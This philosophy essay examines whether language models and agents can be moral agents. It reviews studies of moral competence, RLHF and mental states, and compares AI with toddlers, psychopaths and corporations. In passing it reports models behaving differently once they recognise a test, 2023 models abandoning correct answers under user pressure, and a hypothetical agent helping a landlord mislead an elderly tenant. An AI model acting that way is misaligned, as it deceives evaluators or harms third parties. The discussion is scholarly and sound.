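McCoy and colleagues found a similar dependence on common phrases in o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 and had trained specifically to reason. Models have improved a great deal since then, and today's may not fail where these did. But the comparison between common and rare cases is still a good test, because it doesn't depend on how difficult the task is.

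### Tests that are harder to pass by imitation

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the model for a verdict on a case. In 66 of the papers the cases were fixed in advance, so newer models may have been trained on them. The model's verdicts were compared with some standard, such as the opinions of experts or paid volunteers, in 52 papers.

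Far fewer papers examined how the models reached their verdicts. Only 33 asked for a justification, 28 checked whether the model gave consistent answers to similar cases or repeated questions, and three looked at whether it could tell when it needed more information. In nearly all the papers, the scenario's writer had already picked out the morally relevant facts. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models raw information and left them to find those facts themselves.

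This last gap is serious because, in ordinary life, people often do wrong by failing to notice a moral problem. Somebody who gives a model a story about a doctor, a dying patient and a lie has already told it that there is a moral problem and roughly where it lies.

Snoswell and colleagues recommend that researchers test models on unfiltered information and pay more attention to the quality of the models' reasoning and to whether users can steer them towards different ethical frameworks. They also recommend asking whether answers are reasonable and consistent instead of whether they match a single correct verdict, because they think reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions. But nearly everyone agrees on the answers to some moral questions, and a model that approved of torturing children for fun would be wrong however consistent it was.

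They want to find out when people can rely on models for advice or let them act alone, and they take no position on whether the models are moral agents. Steerability is useful for that purpose, since a Buddhist hospice and a Catholic one may want different advice. But it is a doubtful marker of moral agency, because we would not think better of someone's moral understanding if they adopted a new ethical theory whenever somebody asked them to.

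Testing on unfiltered information is more promising. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to shorten the minutes of a housing association's meeting. In the first version, a line on page nine shows that the committee has decided to ignore a disabled tenant's request for a ramp it had promised to build. In the second, the committee has built the ramp. In the third, it breaks the promise, but the tenant has a different name and the line is on page four. A model that responds to the moral facts should mention the broken promise in the first and third versions and report no problem in the second.

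A test can be worth running even if some systems that are not moral agents pass it by imitation. If 90% of moral agents and 30% of other systems passed, a pass would raise the probability that a system was a moral agent from 50% to 75%. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise it to 90%. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so researchers also have to consider whether a model would behave the same way if it believed the task was real.

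The example changes the facts because asking a model to explain itself is less reliable. Semler cites a study in which features of a prompt biased models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned those features. Champagne makes a similar point about robots, quoting engineers who found that the parts of a system that produce the most trusted explanations need not be the parts that make it perform well. Brophy's criteria accept a sound justification composed after the event, so they would not distinguish an explanation that reports what produced the behaviour from one that does not.

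A model might identify every moral consideration and still not act on any of them. Snoswell and colleagues think current models understand moral concepts much better than they conform to them. If so, asking a model only for its opinions could show that it has some moral concepts and understanding, in Semler's sense, but not whether moral reasons control what it does.

### Novelty, independence and influence

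Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes behaviour that would be difficult to explain as copying. Lu says a machine would need three capacities to have an ethics of its own, rather than rules that people had given it. It must be able to work out which moral principles it should follow, to intend to do what is right because of those principles, and to revise them when it finds that they are inconsistent. Lu defines these capacities by what they do, and leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility also requires consciousness.

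The argument depends on an analogy with board games. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people explained its success by its fast search and human-written rules for evaluating positions. When AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, people explained its success by what it had learned. Its strategies were new, and professionals began to study and adopt them. Lu thinks it is hard to deny that AlphaGo had some insight into Go, although it chose its moves by calculating which would most increase its chance of winning.

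Similarly, a machine might respond to unfamiliar moral cases in new ways, develop principles that nobody had given it, and influence people who learned from its conduct. Lu argues that the best explanation would be that the machine really could reason morally, form intentions and reflect.

The analogy is weakest where it concerns novelty. Anyone can check whether a strange move in Go led to a win, but morality has no comparable test. If a machine said that it was wrong to give people surprise parties, its view would be unusual, but a random generator of moral opinions could have produced it. The novelty would make it less likely that the machine had copied the view. To tell whether the view was insight or noise, people would have to examine the machine's reasons and see whether they fitted other cases.

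Independence is better evidence, because a principle that the machine worked out for itself cannot have come straight from its training text. But independence may be hard to establish, because the text contains most of the moral principles people have ever written down, and one that looks new to the experimenters may appear somewhere obscure in it. Independence also should not be a necessary condition for moral agency, since many decent people take all their principles from their families.

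Influence on humans seems to be the least useful sign of moral agency. Readers have changed their lives to imitate characters in novels, though fictional characters have no inner capacities. The capacities that explain a character's good conduct belong to the novelist. When a language model's advice changes people's lives, a sceptic could likewise credit the people who wrote its training text. Professional Go players' interest in AlphaGo's moves was evidence mainly because they could tell whether the moves worked.

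A hermit would lack this sign. Imagine that she lives alone on an island, works out for herself that birds can suffer, and stops trapping them. She has reasoned, formed an intention and revised her standards without influencing anyone. Lu's account can accommodate her because it treats influence as evidence of the three capacities, not as a fourth capacity. But any account that made influence on others a condition of moral agency would wrongly exclude her.

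Lu denies that current language models can reason morally, because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next token and cannot derive for themselves the principles they should follow. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of Lu's argument. Lu says that a system's capacities are what matter, whatever process produces them, and doesn't think that calculating probabilities of winning stopped AlphaGo from having insight. If so, calculating probabilities of tokens should not by itself rule out moral reasoning in a language model. Researchers could test the second reason, that the models cannot derive principles.

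### Whether existing systems have mental states

Behaviour is good evidence of moral agency only if it has the right kind of cause, which on Semler's account means mental states such as beliefs and intentions. In her thesis, completed in January 2025, she argues that existing AI systems have no such states. Her main examples are the versions of ChatGPT available at the time and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself.

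She considers two theories of what mental states are. One is interpretivism, which she takes from Dennett. On this theory, a system has mental states if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In the version she uses, the description must be useful. She sets aside a weaker version, in which it need only be possible to describe the system this way, because one can describe a volcano as wanting to erupt. She also sets aside a stronger version, in which the description must be indispensable, because then somebody who could explain people entirely by their neurons would have to deny that people have beliefs.

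Semler thinks it is usually simpler to describe ChatGPT as predicting likely text than to keep attributing new beliefs to it. The model might state one opinion and then the opposite if the wording of the prompt changes slightly. In a guessing game, it does not settle on an object in advance as a person would. If a user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

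Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to invent a new name for a historical figure and then give facts about him under that name. It called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" and then said things about Starlight that were true of Robespierre. They argue that the easiest way to explain this, and to predict the model's further answers, is to say that it intends both names to refer to the same person. Semler replies that text prediction can also explain the substitution, and that one such case would not justify treating the model as having intentions in general.

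Semler's reply is fair about a single case, but "it predicts likely text" applies to everything a language model does, so it often gives little help in predicting what the model will do next. This matters more for recent agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) have in mind in *Artificial Persons*. In these agents, software around a language model lets it use tools, keep records and work on a task for a long time. If such an agent reopens a file it has already edited, an engineer may find it very useful to suppose that the agent believes the edit caused an error and wants to fix it. By Semler's own standard of usefulness, the case for attributing mental states to such a system is stronger than for the chatbots she examined.

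She also argues that a real agent must keep learning after its makers release it. If a rule of chess changed, she says, AlphaZero would keep breaking the new rule however often it lost. This is a real difference from a human player, but something can permanently stop learning and still be an agent, since the man with severe memory loss still believes that the wallet he has found belongs to somebody else.

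The second theory is representationalism, which holds that mental states are internal representations of things in the world. To look for these representations, researchers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. One team trained a version of GPT on records of Othello games and reported strong evidence that it had formed an internal model of the board. Semler responds that later researchers tested models on a wider range of tasks and found their internal models too unreliable to count as models of the world. The Othello system is also an unusual case, since it learned only from game records and could not discuss morality.

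Another experiment tested whether models classify objects as people do. Musker and Pavlick described unusual mops, pencils and whistles, varying their structure, why they were made and what they were used for. GPT-3 did poorly, but the facts that affected human judgements affected GPT-4's in similar ways. Semler rightly says that three kinds of object are too few to establish much. But the difference between the two models is also a reason for caution about her side's evidence, because a failure in one generation of models may not appear in the next.

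Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, reviews evidence about systems of roughly GPT-4's generation and finds it "surprisingly inconclusive". The best models sometimes outperformed people on tests of whether a model can work out what others believe, but changing the prompt could change the results substantially. Ward accepts that describing such systems as having beliefs and goals may be useful, and thinks it more plausible that they really have them if they pursue coherent goals across many settings.

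Ward describes work that addresses the problem of imitation. Researchers further trained models to make risky decisions, using examples that never explicitly mentioned risk-taking, and the models could then describe this tendency in themselves. Human authors could not have described a habit the models had only just acquired, so copying explains these descriptions less convincingly than it explains an apology. The result suggests that the models had some access to their own dispositions. It doesn't show that they had any view about whether taking risks was wrong, since a driver can know he is reckless without thinking it wrong.

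Ward knew of no evaluations of whether a model could step back from its own goals, assess them and change them as a result. A similar ability distinguishes the two artificial servants from the same factory, one of which can question whether it should obey.

### Moral reasons or human approval

Semler also asks how well existing systems would do on her other required capacities if they did have mental states. She finds some rudimentary responsiveness to moral reasons but no real moral understanding. Her evidence comes mostly from GPT-4 and models of about the same age, with a few early results on o1.

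Semler's main argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that companies use to make chatbots less offensive and more helpful. People rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give responses that the second model scores highly. Semler compares the result to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason isn't a moral one. She thinks any reasons ChatGPT has are of this kind, because if people had ranked sexist responses highly, it would have given them.

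That last claim is probably true, but it is about the model's history. A woman who grew up among people who admired sexist jokes might have told them too, but that doesn't mean she avoids them now to please her parents. To find out why she avoids them, we would have to see what she does when approval and decency conflict, for instance among friends who would enjoy the joke.

An experimenter could give a model the same test by putting it in a situation where the user, and probably the people who ranked its responses, would prefer an answer that wrongs somebody who isn't present. For example, a landlord might ask for a friendly letter persuading an elderly tenant to give up a right she doesn't know she has. If the model helps whenever the request is polite and the harm is out of sight, Semler's comparison fits it well. If it objects on the tenant's behalf, but stops objecting when it learns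 that she has a lawyer and has already agreed, its conduct is harder to explain as a desire for approval. The finding that models in 2023 gave up correct answers under pressure supports Semler's view of those models.

A clear result would still apply only to the system in the experiment. Semler thinks a bare language model is an unlikely moral agent and that a particular system built around one is a better candidate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further and doubt that a network of the current type could ever be enough by itself. They believe that non-conscious AI systems could in principle be persons in John Rawls's political sense, which requires the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. But they do not think today's agents have these capacities, even with their surrounding software, and they expect that engineers would have to build them in deliberately.

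Their verdict is therefore closer to Semler's than their description of the technology might suggest, though they require more than she does. A person in Rawls's sense exercises these capacities over a complete life, so a program that runs for several minutes may be too short-lived to qualify, even though that would be long enough to deceive the tenant.

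## What a justified set of conditions would include

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require more of a machine than Semler does. To decide who is right, it is better to start from what a moral agent has to be able to do, because comparing their lists with ordinary adults will not settle the question. Moral agents have two roles. They are subject to moral requirements, so they do wrong if they break them, and they can be fit for praise or blame. A feature belongs on the list if nothing could fill one of these roles without it.

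### From two roles to four conditions

Breaking the requirement not to open other people's letters takes an action, meaning conduct guided by the agent's own goals and beliefs. A fire that burns through an envelope has no goals or beliefs, so it does not break the requirement. A mouse that shreds a letter to line its nest has a goal, but it cannot understand the requirement. A moral requirement is supposed to give its subject a reason, so the subject must be able to grasp some consideration behind it, such as that the letter is private or that its owner would mind.

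Blaming someone requires more. Someone who blames a lodger for opening a letter thinks the lodger should and could have left it alone. That assumes he was able to leave it alone on the grounds that it was private, and that opening it was up to him. If someone forced him to open it at knifepoint, he has an excuse. Praising someone involves similar assumptions. A lodger who leaves the letter alone only because he hasn't noticed it deserves no credit for respecting anyone's privacy.

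This gives four candidate conditions: having goals of one's own, understanding moral considerations, being able to act on them, and having control over one's conduct. Neither role has so far required a face, a human origin or the ability to learn.

### Wrongdoing without blame

Semler divides the conditions similarly. She distinguishes deontic moral agents, which can act wrongly, from responsible moral agents, which can also be held accountable for what they do. Of her four capacities, she requires only intentional action and moral concepts for wrongdoing, while accountability also requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

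Semler thinks that many children are deontic moral agents but not yet responsible ones. She imagines a girl called Suzie who punches a classmate. We can agree that Suzie did wrong even though we will never meet her, so we are not calling her act wrong only to teach her, as someone might object. We also mean that Suzie's own punch was wrong, not merely that it would have been wrong if an adult had thrown it.

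Semler argues that wrongdoing requires moral concepts because it would be unfair to hold a being to standards it could not make sense of. A harder objection is that it seems just as unfair to hold a being to standards it understands but could never act on. If fairness sets the conditions for wrongdoing, then wrongdoing also requires some responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler requires only for accountability. She could answer that a man with an irresistible compulsion to steal still wrongs the shopkeeper, and that his compulsion only excuses him. But this man can presumably respond to moral reasons in the rest of his life, and it is less clear whether the same answer applies to a being that never could.

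Huckleberry Finn is also a problem for her requirement of moral understanding, because he believes he ought to turn Jim in and protects him anyway. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck responds to what makes protecting Jim right, even though he can't say what it is. Semler agrees that he responds to moral reasons but denies that he is praiseworthy, because his moral understanding is undeveloped, as one would expect of a teenager. But his age seems irrelevant. A grown man with the same upbringing might have hidden Jim while thinking himself a thief, and most of us would admire him for it. It is safer to require that an agent grasp the considerations that matter, even if it can't articulate them, than to require that it understand why they matter.

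### Correct acts and wrongs that belong to nobody

In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) distinguish doing the morally correct thing from being responsible for it. They think a machine without free will could do the morally correct thing and justify it. They also describe a program that worked out an ethical principle in a limited domain from examples of correct judgements, then used the principle to guide its behaviour.

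This separation suits engineers, who can check a machine's answers without first settling whether it has free will. But as Behdadi and Munthe point out, we normally think that when a moral agent's action is wrong, the agent has done wrong. If the machine gives a patient the wrong drug, Anderson and Anderson seem to be left with a wrong act that they cannot attribute to the machine, and perhaps not to anyone else, which makes it hard to distinguish from bad luck.

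They could reply that "correct" describes the act, as it does when a chess program finds the correct move. But a chess program that blunders wrongs nobody, so correctness in this sense doesn't settle whether a machine can do wrong.

Semler's distinction still holds despite the objection, because she attributes the wrong to Lennie without blaming him. Behdadi and Munthe argue that separating wrongdoing from blame rules out, by definition, some theories of desert on which wrongdoers deserve blame. But most people who believe in deserved blame also accept excuses, so they can agree that some wrongdoers don't deserve blame.

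A critic may answer that someone with an excuse can do wrong only if he is responsible in general. Semler finds it implausible that wrongdoing should depend on a more sophisticated capacity that the wrongdoer isn't using. But she has to accept that nobody is accountable for some wrongs. If an official put a child in charge of welfare payments and the child distributed them unfairly, the official would be accountable for the appointment, but on her view nobody would be accountable for the unfair distribution.

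### Reasons, rivals and degrees

A moral agent must have goals of its own, because something without them can at most be an instrument of wrongdoing. Floridi and Sanders omit this condition, but only because they use "moral agent" for any self-directing source of good or bad effects. The condition requires only that some of the agent's goals guide what it does. These goals can be as simple as a dog's wish for its dinner or as complex as a woman's plans for her retirement.

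An agent needs some grasp of moral considerations to see a requirement as more than an obstacle or a threat. Gudmunsen would accept an agent who acts well out of sympathy but has no moral concepts, while Semler would not. The condition stated here is neutral between them, since someone with no concept of wrongness could still treat another person's pain as a reason against an action. This grasp comes in degrees. A five-year-old may understand what is wrong with hitting long before she understands what is wrong with nepotism.

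The capacity to act on moral considerations matters because, without it, agents would be blamed for failing to do what they could not do. Semler rejects this capacity as a condition of wrongdoing, but not of accountability. The capacity also varies, even within one person. A recovering alcoholic who has promised not to drink may be able to keep that promise at lunchtime but not at midnight.

Control over conduct makes an act the agent's own rather than the work of someone threatening or manipulating the agent. Control may include some ability to revise one's standards. "Deep self" theories, as Semler describes them, judge responsibility by whether an act reflects who the agent really is. Under such a theory, a cruel man might be responsible for cruelty he couldn't restrain, because it was truly his. The fact that it was his is a good reason to think badly of him, but a weaker reason to say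 he should have stopped. Control diminishes gradually as threats get worse or manipulation goes deeper.

### When a threshold is arbitrary

All four conditions come in degrees, so an author with good reasons for them can still make the list arbitrary by setting the thresholds badly. Gudmunsen, for example, suggests that an agent must respond to moral reasons about as well as a typical human. Suppose everyone except one man became much better at noticing other people's needs. He would then fall well below the typical human and, by this standard, might stop being a moral agent, although he had not changed.

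A better threshold marks the point at which the reason for the condition is satisfied. Let *g*(*x*, *r*) be how well *x* grasps the considerations behind a requirement *r*, and let *t*(*r*) be the least grasp with which anyone could follow *r* because of those considerations. Then *x* is subject to *r* only if

*g*(*x*, *r*) ≥ *t*(*r*)

The threshold for the rule against hitting is low, and the one for the rule against nepotism is higher. As far as grasp is concerned, *x* can do wrong if it reaches the threshold for at least one requirement. So Semler can be right that a being either is or isn't capable of wrongdoing, even though grasp comes in degrees. Similarly, a person either owes money or doesn't, but some people owe far more than others. Semler accepts that there will still be borderline cases.

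A threshold can also be reasonable for one purpose and arbitrary for another. Clinicians typically diagnose psychopathy at a score of 30 out of 40 on a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes psychopathy as a continuum with a conventional threshold. The cut-off helps researchers decide whom to study, but it gives us no reason to hold a man who scores 29 responsible and excuse one who scores 30. Similarly, no child becomes able to do wrong on the day she reaches the legal age of criminal responsibility, but courts need a rule they can apply without examining every child's mind.

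### Six candidates

In the table below, entries marked "open (evidence)" depend on an unsettled fact, and those marked "open (theory)" depend on an unsettled philosophical dispute.

| Candidate | Goals of its own | Grasp of moral considerations | Capacity to act on them | Control over conduct | Can it do wrong? | Can it be accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | No |
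| Toddler | Yes | Very little | Very little | Limited | Probably not | No |
| Adult with psychopathy | Yes | Some; depth open (evidence) | Open (evidence) | Mostly | Probably | Open (evidence and theory) |
| Fully paralysed adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over her decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Corporation | Open (theory) | Through its policies and members | Through its policies and members | Open (theory) | Open (theory) | Open (theory) |
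| Language-model agent | Open (evidence and theory) | Open (evidence) | Open (evidence) | Open (theory) | Open (evidence and theory) | Open (evidence and theory) |

Semler argues that toddlers cannot do wrong because they cannot yet grasp or apply moral ideas at all. But Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, describes research in which children as young as three could tell moral rules from conventions. If that ability shows some grasp of moral ideas, children may become able to do wrong soon after they turn three.

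The paralysed adult meets every condition, because they concern what she could do if she had the means. Johnson's requirement of an outward bodily event would exclude her, but neither role justifies that requirement.

### Psychopathy

According to Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, theorists tend to agree that psychopaths cannot competently recognise or respond to moral reasons, although they can work out perfectly well how to get what they want. Philosophers give different reasons why this would make them not responsible. Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* lists arguments that they lack moral understanding, moral rationality, personhood or fully developed reactive attitudes.

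The evidence of an impairment is weaker than this agreement suggests. In 1995, the psychologist Robert Blair published an influential experiment on whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventions. Sackris notes that only ten psychopaths took part, and that the conclusion rested on the six who answered differently from the comparison group. Blair had expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, but they tended to treat conventions as moral rules. Sackris suggests that they may have wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up.

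Later attempts to replicate the result failed. A 2020 review of 25 years of research, led by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, concluded that psychopaths appear to make moral judgements as capably as other people. In a separate article, *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Larsen writes that researchers are increasingly abandoning theories that an emotional disorder impairs psychopaths' moral judgement.

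Sinnott-Armstrong replies, in effect, that a person can state a moral rule without appreciating it. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a task that measures whether words such as "murder" trigger an automatic negative response in less than a second. The words had this effect on prisoners low in psychopathy but little or no effect on those high in it, although the latter responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths are not accountable, even though their crimes express their characters.

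The result is hard to fake, but an automatic reaction differs from appreciation. A homicide detective may hear the word "murder" so often that she stops reacting to it, but still knows better than most of us why murder is wrong.

Arguments from psychopaths' emotions to their lack of responsibility can also use one word in two senses. In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) criticises David Shoemaker's argument that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive to moral reasons and therefore not criminally responsible. Finlay thinks that terms such as "insensitive" are ambiguous, and that the argument either depends on the ambiguity or conflicts with the evidence. A landlord, for example, may be insensitive to his tenants' hardship because he is unable to see it or because he doesn't care. We might excuse him for being unable to see it, but we would blame him for not caring.

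A psychopath who cheats a widow probably wrongs her, because the best evidence suggests he knows cheating is wrong. Whether he is accountable depends on whether he could have acted on that knowledge, which studies of moral judgement do not measure. It also depends on whether accountability requires appreciation in Sinnott-Armstrong's sense.

### Corporations

Suppose a chemicals company dumps untreated waste in a river to save money. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that the company itself can be responsible if it controls its actions, intends them and knows they are harmful. He draws on the philosopher Peter French, who located a corporation's agency in its organisational chart and decision-making policies, and on Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that voting procedures can produce a group agent distinct from its members.

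A company's decision can differ from its members' views. In a hypothetical case, three directors agree that the company will release its waste only if doing so is legal, safe for fish and safe for people. Each director doubts a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three think the waste should stay in the tank. But when they vote on the claims one at a time, each passes by two votes to one, and the company releases the waste against the judgment of every director.

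If the waste poisons the river, someone who believes in group agents can say the company acted on a view of its own. A sceptic can say the directors are at fault because they should have noticed what their procedure had produced. Both accounts fit everything that happened in the boardroom, so the dispute is about what counts as an agent.

Courtenage also compares design to covert manipulation. The people who create a company or a machine fix the goals it acts on, and he thinks this normally excuses it from responsibility. In his view, the excuse doesn't apply to a company because its decisions depend on human members who can choose freely. But if the company's freedom comes entirely from its members, the sceptic has another reason to hold them responsible instead.

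### Language-model agents

A language-model agent has no human members to give it this freedom. Courtenage allows that a machine might be responsible if its designers' influence fell below some threshold, though he is unsure whether anyone could identify it. The amount of influence seems less important than whether the machine can reconsider the standards its designers gave it.

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) tests AI systems against List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai grants that one could argue a language model meets all three, but questions its control, because a system that represents one action as better may be unable to take it. This doubt is reasonable for a chatbot that can only write text for somebody else to act on, but weaker for an agent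 with access to a landlord's email, which can send a misleading letter to a tenant or leave it unsent.

Experiments could show whether such an agent would hold the letter back for the tenant's sake, but not whether goals that a company trained into the agent could count as its own. Such goals could count as the agent's own on a view like Frankfurt's, which ignores where an agent's values came from, but on Courtenage's view they could only if the design was weak enough.
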